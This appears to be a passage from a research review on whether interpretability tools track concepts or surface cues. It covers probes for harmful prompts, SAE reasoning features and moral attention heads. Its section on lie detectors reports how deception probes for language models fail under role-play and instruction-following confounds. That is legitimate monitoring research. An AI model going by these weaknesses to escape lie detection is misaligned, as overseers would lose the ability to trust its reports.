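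The cleaned prompts provide good evidence that the probes respond to form, but the paraphrases are harder to interpret. A probe could reach 100% on the last column by labeling everything that GPT-4o paraphrases "benign", including harmful requests. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts in the same way would test this. Some of the cleaned prompts are also odd, because the instructions to GPT-4o called for replacements that resembled the harmful terms and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might associate such a phrase with the original, so some false alarms may be less superficial than they look.

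When the dataset changed, probes made the opposite error and missed harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on benign prompts from Alpaca and malicious prompts from one of two datasets, then tested it on two other malicious datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes recognized at most 43.4% of the harmful prompts, whereas random guessing would have caught about half. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B was 99.4% accurate on the kind of data it was trained on but caught only 0.4% of AdvBench and 0.5% of HarmBench. A likely reason is that its malicious examples came from a dataset of forbidden questions, whereas AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of commands. A probe that had partly learned to separate questions from commands would label harmful commands as benign.

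These failures are better evidence about the datasets than about what the models represent. The training data contained few, if any, harmless prompts in the same form as the malicious ones, so the probes had little chance to learn to ignore that form. Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right on at least 96.5% of prompts in each of four datasets. This suggests that the models have information about harmfulness that the probes failed to use. But this test used original prompts, which can also be classified well from word counts alone, so it doesn't show how the models would handle the cleaned ones.

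### Lie detectors under role-play

Probes for lies face two problems that are easy to confuse. The training texts can contain a surface cue that predicts the label, and researchers can disagree about which texts should count as lies.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, dealt with a surface cue in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They had three models answer about 1,500 yes/no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who denies the relevant facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Most of the probes from earlier work separated the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But each false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", so a probe could read the label from the system prompt without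 considering the answer.

The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. They also built three datasets in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more likely than a true one. In the second, the system prompt describes a character who privately holds a false belief, without telling the model to express it. In the third, the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true one violates it. One prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers are "(13)", which is true, and "[11]", which is false.

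The table shows AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe and five of the earlier probes. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually rates the false answer as more truthful than the true one.

| Probe and training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Private belief | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe: simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
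| DolusChat: true and false answers in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie: true and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Roleplay: characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE: facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
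| "Did you lie?": activations at the model's reply to this question | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

The last two probes fell below chance once both answers shared a prompt. Their training data had the same flaw as the first test, since the honest and dishonest examples came with different instructions. The DolusChat and Marks/Bürger Lie probes performed almost as well as before. Their training data contained true and false statements in the same context, so the probes could not learn to predict the label from the instructions.

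DolusChat's AUC of 0.032 on the formatting test means that it ranked the false answer higher in about 97% of comparisons. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round on two of the other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that the probes partly track whether an answer follows instructions, and that this helps explain the probes' failures under role-play.

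That explanation is incomplete, because a true answer also violates the instructions when the system prompt calls for a flat-earther, yet DolusChat did well there. The "Did you lie?" probe shows the reverse on Gemma 4 31B, where it was nearly perfect on all three special datasets but scored 0.171 with shared character prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of other confounds they haven't found.

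The new probe's perfect scores on the special datasets are not very surprising, because its training data was designed so that truth didn't correlate with likelihood or compliance. In one third of that data, a system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, but the labels still marked whether the answer was true. The probe's score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because it was trained on different material (city locations, Spanish translations and chemical symbols). It scored at least 0.900 on all three models, with both separate and shared prompts. So a simple linear probe can separate true from false answers under role-play, provided that it can't fit its training data by learning an easier distinction.

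Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether deception probes detect intent to mislead. They applied two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built for Llama 3.3 70B to responses that resemble deception but aren't meant to mislead anyone. One probe was trained on facts paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the other on role-play. They counted every response as honest, so any response a probe flagged was a false positive.

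| Task | What the model writes | Responses labeled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | an obviously ironic statement | 87% to 100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | a false statement, as part of a game | 87% to 100% |
| Recital | a character's made-up excuse, as a line in a play | 87% to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | what a 14th-century farmer might believe | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |
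| Alien | a visitor's description of Earth | below 36% |
| Paraphrase or translation | someone else's deceptive reply in other words | below 36% |

None of these responses was meant to mislead, so intent to mislead can't be triggering the alarms. Falsehood could explain the alarms for sarcasm and "wrong answers only". It may also explain the low alarm rate for the alien, because the alien in Gupta and colleagues' printed example correctly says that Russia is the largest country.

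A surface difference may explain why the probes flagged recitals but not paraphrases. A recital consists only of the deceptive excuse. In the printed examples, the paraphrases and translations also include helpful remarks, such as a sentence introducing the new version. Gupta and colleagues averaged the probe's score over all tokens of the response, so these remarks could have diluted the excuse's score. To check this, researchers could score only the excuse's tokens.

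The two studies define lying differently. Gupta and colleagues label the medieval peasant's mistakes honest because the model is openly playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues label a medieval physician's mistakes as lies because they contradict what the model says as an assistant and could misinform a user. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's responses. These flags are errors under the first definition, but under the second, the flags on false responses are correct. Balancing a dataset on length or vocabulary cannot settle this disagreement, so a study of deception needs to state whether a probe should detect falsehood or intent to deceive.

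### Results that held up against text baselines

Other studies compared probes with classifiers given only the text, and the probes performed clearly better. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* used 1,128 questions, 188 at each of the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, from remembering a fact to creating something new. The main potential confound was the verb, because questions about remembering often contain "define" or "list", while those about evaluating contain "justify".

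The study trained two text baselines, one on sentence embeddings and one on TF-IDF word counts, which give more weight to words found in few texts.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | 62% |
| TF-IDF | 73% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 90% |

Wording is therefore a strong cue to the level, but the probe makes fewer than half as many errors as the better baseline. The probe mostly confuses neighboring levels, such as analyzing and evaluating, which human raters also find hard to separate. The baselines' errors are more scattered, which suggests that the probe picks up something about the order of the levels.

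The probe also confused applying with creating, which is an exception because the two levels aren't adjacent. The authors suspect this is because both often use commands, which would suggest that surface form affected the results. Accuracy reached 90% at layer 2 of Qwen3 4B and layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B. Information available so early may be closer to phrasing than to an estimate of how much thought a question requires, though an early layer could in principle represent either.

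The misleading queries in *Structured but Silent* provide stronger evidence. The paper's probes predict whether a query needs outside information (source), whether it needs calculation or other processing (transformation), and whether it requires a change in an external system (world effect). One misleading query mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that live data is needed, but the requested number is already in the query.

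Each misleading query targets one of the three properties. The table compares the probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the best of three text baselines: word and word-pair counts, the same counts plus short character sequences, and sentence embeddings.

| Property | Misleading queries | Best text baseline | Probe | Probe on the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 77 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 97.3% |
| Transformation | 70 | 55.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% |
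| World effect | 73 | 79.5% | 97.3% | 99.2% |
| All three correct | 220 | 38.6% | 60.5% | 94.0% |

The probes performed best on every property. This held across four model families, with all three properties right for 58.2% to 62.3% of queries. If each answer were a guess with a 50% chance of being right, all three would be right for 12.5% of queries.

Results for the separate properties are more mixed. The probe beats the best baseline by six queries on source and eight on transformation, which is suggestive but small. Its lead is clearest on world effect, but the study labels that property strictly by the explicit verbs in the query, so "find a hotel" doesn't count as a change even if the user probably wants to book one. A probe that recognizes verbs such as "book" and "delete" in context could therefore do very well without representing a more abstract notion of changing the world.

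The misleading queries also didn't mislead the baselines equally. A classifier that always followed the planted cue would get nearly every query wrong, but the word-count baseline got 79.5% of the world-effect queries right, so many of those queries must have contained other words that indicated the correct answer. This makes the test easier than it sounds, but the probe's accuracy still fell from 97% to 67% on transformation.

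### Why beating a word count isn't enough

A probe can outperform a text baseline by making better use of the same kind of cue. Suppose every reasoning prompt contains a comparison, such as "taller than", "older than" or "heavier than", while the other prompts contain none. A word-count classifier has to learn each adjective separately. A language model has already learned in training that these words are alike, so its activations may have a direction for comparatives in general. A probe on that direction could reach 95% accuracy where the word-count classifier reaches 80%, even though neither detects reasoning.

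This advantage is largest when there are few training texts. The Bloom study used six-fold cross-validation and trained each classifier on 940 questions. Many informative verbs would occur only a few times in a set that small, and TF-IDF treats "enumerate" and "list" as unrelated words. Part of the 17-point gap between the probe and TF-IDF could come from the probe's better handling of synonyms.

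Word counts also discard much of a text's form. The default settings in widely used software remove punctuation and single letters, so they would drop the labels A to D from a multiple-choice question. A probe can easily detect that layout, as Devbunova's results show. Adding counts of short character sequences recovers some of the form, but not patterns that span the whole text, such as a story followed by a question. Sentence embeddings represent synonyms similarly but can lose the exact wording, which may be why they scored lower than TF-IDF on the Bloom questions.

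A stronger baseline, such as a small language model fine-tuned on the texts, would catch more of these cues. But its score could also reflect the concept itself, as with the fine-tuned model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA.

Testing the probe on texts where the cue and the concept disagree avoids much of this problem. For the Bloom probe, one such text could ask someone to "list" the flaws in an argument they have never seen, which requires evaluation despite the verb. Another could ask them to "justify" a claim by repeating a reason from the textbook. A probe that relied on verbs or their synonyms would get both wrong.

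## Do model features and circuits track the concept or the cue word?

Researchers can test SAE features and circuits the same way they test probes, with texts in which the cue word and the concept disagree. In studies from 2026, most of the features researchers tested this way followed words rather than the concept. Features that an SAE learned from whole passages did better than those it learned from single tokens. Researchers also tested attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The heads that seemed to track morality did not depend on the word "morally", but they weren't specific to morality either.

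### Inserting cue words into other text

Ma and colleagues selected their "reasoning features" by comparing 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages from the Pile, most of them ordinary web text. The reasoning texts in the s1K dataset were step-by-step solutions to hard math problems, and those in the General Inquiry dataset were reasoned answers to questions on many subjects. The researchers cut each text to 64 tokens and ranked the features by Cohen's d. In the main experiments, the top 100 features had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset. These differences are fairly large, but the reasoning texts and the Pile passages also differ in subject, genre and vocabulary.

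To test whether words alone could activate a feature, the researchers listed the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens into 500 Pile passages, for example three at the start, and again used Cohen's d to compare the feature's activation in the altered and unaltered passages.

They tried eight ways of inserting tokens, including pairs, triples, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They then classified each feature by its strongest response.

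| Classification | Effect of insertion | Share of the top 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | anything less | 10% to 55% |

The paper's headline range, 45% to 90%, combines the first three rows. The paper gives it for all 22 configurations, but it applies only to the 14 main ones, which are shown in the table. The other eight range from 43% to 96%. The share of features that were token-driven in the strict sense varies much more, and was at most 8% on the two Gemma 2 models.

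Chance can't explain even the weak effects, because with 500 passages in each group a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero. But a weak effect doesn't show that the inserted tokens explain a feature's high rank. If a feature separates reasoning from other text with a d of 0.9 and the tokens produce a d of 0.3, something else may account for most of the difference.

The size of the activations supports this caution. In one configuration (Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, s1K), inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 in reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 in reasoning text, so the means probably reflect a few features with very high activations.

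A comparison of two reasoning datasets, without any insertion, also casts doubt on the "reasoning" label. A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both. Across the six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined features that the inserted tokens had not activated, with a limit of 20 per configuration. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro the tokens and texts that activated a feature most and asked it to guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round:

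- a text without reasoning that fits the guess, which counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts
- a paraphrase of a reasoning text that had activated the feature, which counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum

The search ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds. Gemini then used all the results to classify the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or not. In the main experiments, it classified none of the 248 features it examined as genuine.

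One of these features was active in an explanation of how to multiply 63 by 400 in two steps. Gemini guessed that it detects language about handling parts one at a time. The feature was strongly active in a text about ironing shirts that mentioned pressing the collars "separately", but almost inactive in a paraphrase that calculated the time from ten-thirty to noon without such words.

Whether these are counterexamples depends on what counts as reasoning. The ironing text describes a plan, and many researchers would call planning a form of reasoning. Some paraphrases also seem to have lost the reasoning along with the cue words. In one original, the writer thinks through how to answer a question about progress in AI, but the apparent paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly.

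The procedure also looks for counterexamples without measuring how common they are. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind, so a feature could respond correctly to 94% of them and still fail. In practice, counterexamples were easy to find. Of the 153 features for which the paper gives the number of rounds, 115 needed no more than two, so at least three in ten of Gemini's attempts on them produced counterexamples. This is good evidence that none of these features tracks reasoning regardless of wording, but it doesn't show that they track only wording.

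### Why sparse coding can favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why SAE features might favor cues. They describe the activation for a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that occurs in all the reasoning texts, such as "wait", and a is the cue's strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between reasoning texts, such as the phrasing and the division into steps, and b is its overall strength. g has a normal distribution with variance 1/(k − 1) along each of k − 1 other directions. All k directions are orthogonal.

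The theorem assumes an ideal SAE whose dictionary W consists of exactly these k directions. The SAE describes h by the weights z that minimize

‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which keeps the description sparse. The best solution moves every weight toward zero by λ/2 and sets any weight smaller than λ/2 to exactly zero. The cue has all its strength in one direction, so it keeps a weight of a − λ/2. The varying part is spread so thinly that most of its weights fall below the threshold. The expected squared length of what remains of it is at most

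b²·√(2/π)·exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

This bound shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. For example, if a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, a weight must exceed 0.25 to survive. The table uses the exact formula from the proof.

| Directions in the varying part | Typical weight in each | Squared length kept, varying part | Squared length kept, cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 42% | 56% |
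| 25 | 0.20 | 8% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.2% | 56% |

A second theorem covers SAEs that keep only the K largest weights. They recover at most a fraction (K/(k − 1))·(2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2) of the varying part, where k is the number of directions. With 10 weights and 10,000 directions, this limit is about 2%.

Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model that motivates their experiments. It covers a single decoding step with a perfect dictionary and leaves out how an SAE learns one. The conclusion also follows partly from the model's assumption that the cue has one stable direction and reasoning has none. If all reasoning texts shared a direction for reasoning itself, the SAE would keep it for the same reason it keeps the cue.

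The researchers limit their conclusion to individual features that rank high when reasoning is compared with other text. Some features may respond to both a cue and an aspect of reasoning, and a model may spread information about reasoning across many features.

### Features learned from whole passages

Training an SAE on the average activation over a passage reduces the advantage of a single word. In an average over 128 tokens, a vector present at only one token shrinks to 1/128 of its size, while a vector present at every token keeps its full size. The advantage doesn't disappear entirely, because attention heads can carry information about a cue to later tokens.

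Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on such averages of Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations, taken over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of a chunk. Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring chunk from the same document, and Joint-Chunk does both. For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, on the same text.

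In each SAE, they looked for one feature for each of five kinds of reasoning: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. To rank high, a feature had to be active more often on its own kind of reasoning than on the other kinds or on ordinary text. This is stricter than comparing reasoning with web text, because a feature that detects a general explanatory style would not rank high. They fixed the features and their cut-offs before testing them on new passages.

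They then measured two rates. Cue-free recall is the share of passages in which a feature still detects the reasoning without the verbal cues. Cue-only rejection is the share of passages with the cues but not the reasoning in which the feature stays below its cut-off. For backtracking, a cue-free text might be "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and a cue-only text might be "Please wait by the entrance".

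When the cue words were absent, the Mean-Chunk feature for backtracking had a recall of 66%, while both token-level SAEs had under 5%. On the original passages, which contain the cues, the token-level Temporal SAE had the highest recall, so a researcher who tested only on those passages would have chosen an SAE that misses most backtracking without cues.

Averaging the two rates gives a combined score. A feature that is always active gets 50%, and so does one that is never active, because it rejects every cue-only passage but detects no cue-free one.

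| SAE | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Temporal (token level) | 25.9% |
| BatchTopK (token level) | 46.6% |
| Joint-Chunk (three variants) | 59.2% to 64.0% |

Temporal's score is so low that its features must have been active on at least 48% of the cue-only passages. The Joint-Chunk features beat a feature that ignores its input by only 9 to 14 percentage points, so they are far from reliable detectors of reasoning. Removing the usual cue words also leaves other wording that a feature could learn to detect, such as "return" and "try another" in the cue-free example above.

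The poor results of the token-level SAEs agree with those of Ma and colleagues. But the SAEs in this comparison were all trained on the same layer of the same language model, and their features passed at very different rates. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from how an SAE learns its features, so they aren't evidence that the language model lacks a representation of reasoning.

### Why almost every attention head looked moral

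Liga and colleagues tested whether a "moral" component responds to moral content, to judgments by any norm, or to the word "morally". They used 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters.

They first looked for attention heads that affect moral answers, using 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs, each made up of a better and a worse version of a phrase. They patched one head's output at a time from the better version into the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. It would be wrong to call them all moral heads, and the study describes three ways such a comparison can mislead.

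One is to compare raw effects. In most of the models without instruction tuning, the average effect of a head was 1.5 to 2.3 times as large on moral pairs as on descriptive ones, so nearly every head looked moral. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect on a pair by the sum for all heads:

share of head = |effect of head| / sum of |effects| of all heads

Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 on a moral pair and 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 on a descriptive pair. Each head's effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but the heads account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the total effect on both pairs, so no head is specific to morality.

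A second problem arises when the control prompts use a different frame, meaning the fixed text around the phrase. The moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the descriptive ones in phrases such as "is typically", with different answer words. In a trial on Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers replaced the descriptive pairs with 81 pairs about other norms, using the same frame and answer words as the moral pairs. The average effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on the original controls, but 1.03 times the effect on the new ones. The original excess therefore came from the frame, the answer words or the descriptive content of the controls, not from morality.

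The third is to select heads and test them on the same pairs. Even measured by shares, 210 of the 512 heads had a larger share of the effect on the moral pairs than on the pairs about other norms, because any two sets of prompts divide the effect among heads somewhat differently. The heads that rank highest on one set do so partly because of that set's peculiarities. Liga and colleagues therefore kept the top ten heads of each model from the original search and tested them on new pairs.

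### The moral heads on new pairs

The new minimal pairs differed in one to three tokens. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 of them. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators agreed with the intended better version and the intended type of standard, and its moral rating was suitably high or low. This left 227 pairs.

| Category | Example (better / worse) | Pairs |
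|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Manners | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
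| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

The annotators' average moral rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms. Every phrase appeared in two prompts that began with the same two introductory sentences. After the phrase, one prompt ended with "is morally" and the other with "is". The answer score was the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong".

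The selected heads carried about the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms. Across the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers decided in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful preference, and both intervals lie within that range.

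The word doesn't explain the heads' role either. Without the word, the heads still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads. Liga and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with averages to remove their specific contribution. With the word present, this reduced the models' preference for the better version by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about other norms, compared with 18% and 21% without the word.

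Judgment by any norm fits best of the three readings, but it turned out to be too narrow. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is open to judgment, as in winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was absent, the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.09). The heads seem to take part in evaluating what is good or bad, including things that merely happen to a person. Language models, rather than the annotators, checked these 58 pairs, so this result is less certain.

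The heads also mattered for text written by other people. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. When the models chose between two versions labeled A and B, removing the heads had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets in only six of the 14 models on moral pairs, and in seven on pairs about other norms.

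### The moral features detect the word

The SAE features gave nearly the opposite result. Liga and colleagues searched 14 SAEs for features that changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair, and found 37 to 222 in each. Far fewer features separated moral pairs from pairs about other norms. Most of the features may therefore respond to norms in general, or they may respond to the ending "is morally", which the moral pairs and the pairs about other norms shared but the neutral pairs lacked.

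To separate the two explanations, the researchers exchanged the endings. The table gives the average activation of 91 such features in Llama-3.2-1B.

| Content of the prompt | Ends in "morally" | Ends in a neutral word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

A neutral phrase that ends in "morally" activates the features far more than a moral phrase that doesn't. The moral prompts score higher in both columns, so content also has some effect, but a much smaller one than the word.

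The new pairs confirmed this. With "morally" present, the features' activation on descriptive pairs was 70% to 99% of their activation on moral pairs. Without it, their activation on moral pairs fell to 1% to 33% of its level with the word. The features were about four-fifths as active with "ethically" as with "morally", half as active with "socially", and a third as active with "logically". When "Morally speaking" opened the sentence, they were hardly more active than without a cue, so they mostly detect the word at the position where the researchers read the activations.

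The choice of control determined what kind of feature the search found. When the researchers selected features by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms in the same frame, they found a smaller set that did respond to content. In 11 of the 14 SAEs, these features activated on descriptive pairs at only 9% to 40% of their level on moral pairs.

These results are better evidence about the SAEs than about the language models. The SAEs reconstructed individual prompts fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 SAEs reconstructed that difference worse, on average, than if they had treated the two versions as identical. An SAE that misses most of the difference could also miss a representation of moral content.

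### The models still represent the moral category

Other tests suggest that the models do have such a representation. Liga and colleagues gave the models five example sentences, then had them complete a phrase followed by "is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards (moral, prudential and so on), the most probable one matched the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing.

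A classifier could also read the category from the output of the selected heads, with a median accuracy of 83%. But it did equally well on the output of ten random heads, so the category can be read from many places in the model. In the eight smallest models, the researchers found a direction associated with moral words and removed it from the activations. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and had less effect, or none, on the other pairs. The moral category therefore has a small influence on the answer.

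The category could still be confounded with topic, since moral pairs involve different situations from prudential pairs. To test this, the researchers wrote 23 "twins", pairs whose members share a situation but differ in who bears the consequence. One twin contrasts driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt (moral) with driving off without fastening your own (prudential). A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral member in 90% of the twins.

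This rules out the situation as an explanation, but the classifier might have learned that moral phrases tend to mention other people. In the seatbelt example, only the moral version mentions another person, and some of the SAE features that separated moral pairs from other norms in the main set responded to words such as "stranger" and "child". Twins in which both versions mention another person, but only one puts that person at risk, would test for this cue.

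### One object phrase in GPT-2

A cue can also be a word that researchers regard as interchangeable filler. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* generated 300 prompts for GPT-2 small by randomly combining names, places, sentence patterns and eight objects. The model had to name the person who receives the object, so the choice of object should make no difference. Overall, the model was right on 79.7% of the prompts.

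It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Changing this one phrase moved accuracy by more than 85 percentage points. The names, places and sentence patterns were random, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. The difference recurred in five random sets of 300 prompts, where the failure rate with "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%.

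The SAE feature that best separated failures from successes had the automatic label "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, exactly matching the counts for the phrase "the keys". A yes/no marker for the phrase would have a d of about 2.91, with the variances weighted by class size, and an AUC of 0.838, compared with 2.93 and 0.839 for the feature. The phrase therefore accounts for nearly all of the feature's apparent ability to predict failure.

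The researchers then tested whether the feature causes the failures by subtracting its contribution from the activations at every token. The model answered two of the 45 prompts correctly after this change, compared with three before. The model may have already made the error by the layer they edited, or other features may carry the same information about the phrase.

The second possibility fits the results from the five sets of prompts. The "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one set. In each of the other four, the top feature was one of three that had a d between 2.78 and 2.90 in the original set. These features probably respond to "the keys" too. If so, which feature ranks first is close to random, even though the phrase is consistently important.

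The model may also have identified the recipient in the cases counted as failures. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the recipient's name, but "the" is a natural continuation of "John gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". Comparing the probabilities of the two names would show whether the phrase disrupts the model's choice between them or only makes a different kind of sentence more likely.

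## How can an existing dataset be balanced?

Researchers can often reduce a confound in an existing dataset without writing new texts. They can delete texts that contain the cue, pair up similar texts from the two classes, give some texts more weight than others, or use a classifier to choose which texts to delete. Each method balances only what the researchers measure, and each either discards data or makes estimates less precise.

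### Down-sampling by cue

In the original collection of 1,000 reasoning prompts and 1,000 others, the cue was a digit or the word "therefore":

| | Reasoning | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 900 | 145 |
| Cue absent | 100 | 855 |

The simplest remedy is to delete every prompt with the cue. This leaves 100 reasoning prompts and 855 others, or 100 of each if the researcher also equalizes the class sizes. A probe can't learn the cue from these 200 prompts, but the researcher also can't use them to test how the cue affects the probe.

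Down-sampling within rows keeps more data. The researcher randomly deletes prompts from the larger cell in each row until the two cells are equal. Each class then has 145 prompts with the cue and 100 without it, and the accuracy of the cue-only rule falls from 87.8% on the full collection to 50%.

This procedure keeps 490 of the 2,000 prompts, or 24.5%. When the classes are the same size, the share kept is 1 − D, where D is the difference between the cue's rates in the two classes (here 0.900 − 0.145 = 0.755). In the trimmed collection, where digits appear in 18% and 12% of the prompts, D is 0.06, so down-sampling would keep 94%. Down-sampling therefore discards little data when the residual confound is small, but most of the data when it is severe.

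Balancing also changes the mix of prompts within each class. Prompts without the cue, such as logic puzzles, rise from 10% to 41% of the reasoning class, so a probe's accuracy applies to that new mix.

Removing cues by deleting examples shrinks a dataset quickly when there are many cues. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) searched the SNLI hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between the words. The pattern "in … bed", for example, occurs with the label "contradiction" 94.2% of the time. They deleted every training example that contained at least one pattern occurring with a single label more often than a chosen threshold. As a control, they trained the same models on random subsets with the same size and label distribution.

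The table shows the accuracy of one of these models, ESIM. "Easy" test items contain only patterns that indicate the correct label, and "hard" items contain only patterns that indicate a wrong one.

| Threshold | Data kept | Easy items: cleaned / random | Hard items: cleaned / random | All items: cleaned / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0% | 62.5% / 94.6% | 53.8% / 48.9% | 65.3% / 76.8% |
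| 0.6 | 19.8% | 79.4% / 96.6% | 63.6% / 62.2% | 78.6% / 83.6% |
| 0.7 | 43.8% | 88.2% / 97.2% | 68.8% / 64.2% | 83.8% / 85.9% |
| 0.8 | 67.4% | 92.1% / 97.3% | 70.9% / 67.9% | 86.2% / 86.9% |
| none | 100% | 97.6% | 68.2% | 87.6% |

At every threshold, ESIM did better on the hard items after training on the cleaned data than after training on a random subset of the same size, so it relied less on the patterns. But only the two mildest thresholds gave better results than training on all the data. Stricter cleaning removed so many examples that the loss outweighed the benefit. This trade-off may be less severe for probes, which need less data. Even the strictest threshold left about 22,000 examples, far more than the probing datasets described earlier contain.

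Down-sampling can also separate several cues from one another. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. A model might use learned information about the rivers' lengths, or it might choose the more famous river, the one mentioned first, or the one whose name is more closely associated with words such as "longest". These cues overlap in real data. The tallest mountains, for example, tend to be famous because they are tall.

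For each comparison, Lehmann and colleagues recorded whether each of the three cues favored the correct answer and whether the model's own estimates of the two numbers put the entities in the right order. These four yes/no features have 16 possible combinations. Within each prompt template, they removed comparisons until every combination had as many as the smallest. Each feature then favored the correct answer in exactly half of the comparisons and was independent of the others, alone or in combination.

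They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue favored the correct answer by its accuracy when the cue didn't. Order had the largest effect on every model, and Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as accurate when the correct answer was in the position it preferred. The ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. For the model's own numbers, the ratio rose to about 1.5 in the largest models. Because the subset is balanced, fame can't account for the effect of knowledge or vice versa. Lehmann and colleagues point out that balancing protects only against the cues they measured.

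The size of the smallest combination determines how much data can be kept. If it contains 1% of the comparisons, cutting all 16 combinations to that size keeps 16% of the data. Each additional yes/no feature doubles the number of combinations and usually makes the smallest one smaller.

### Matching

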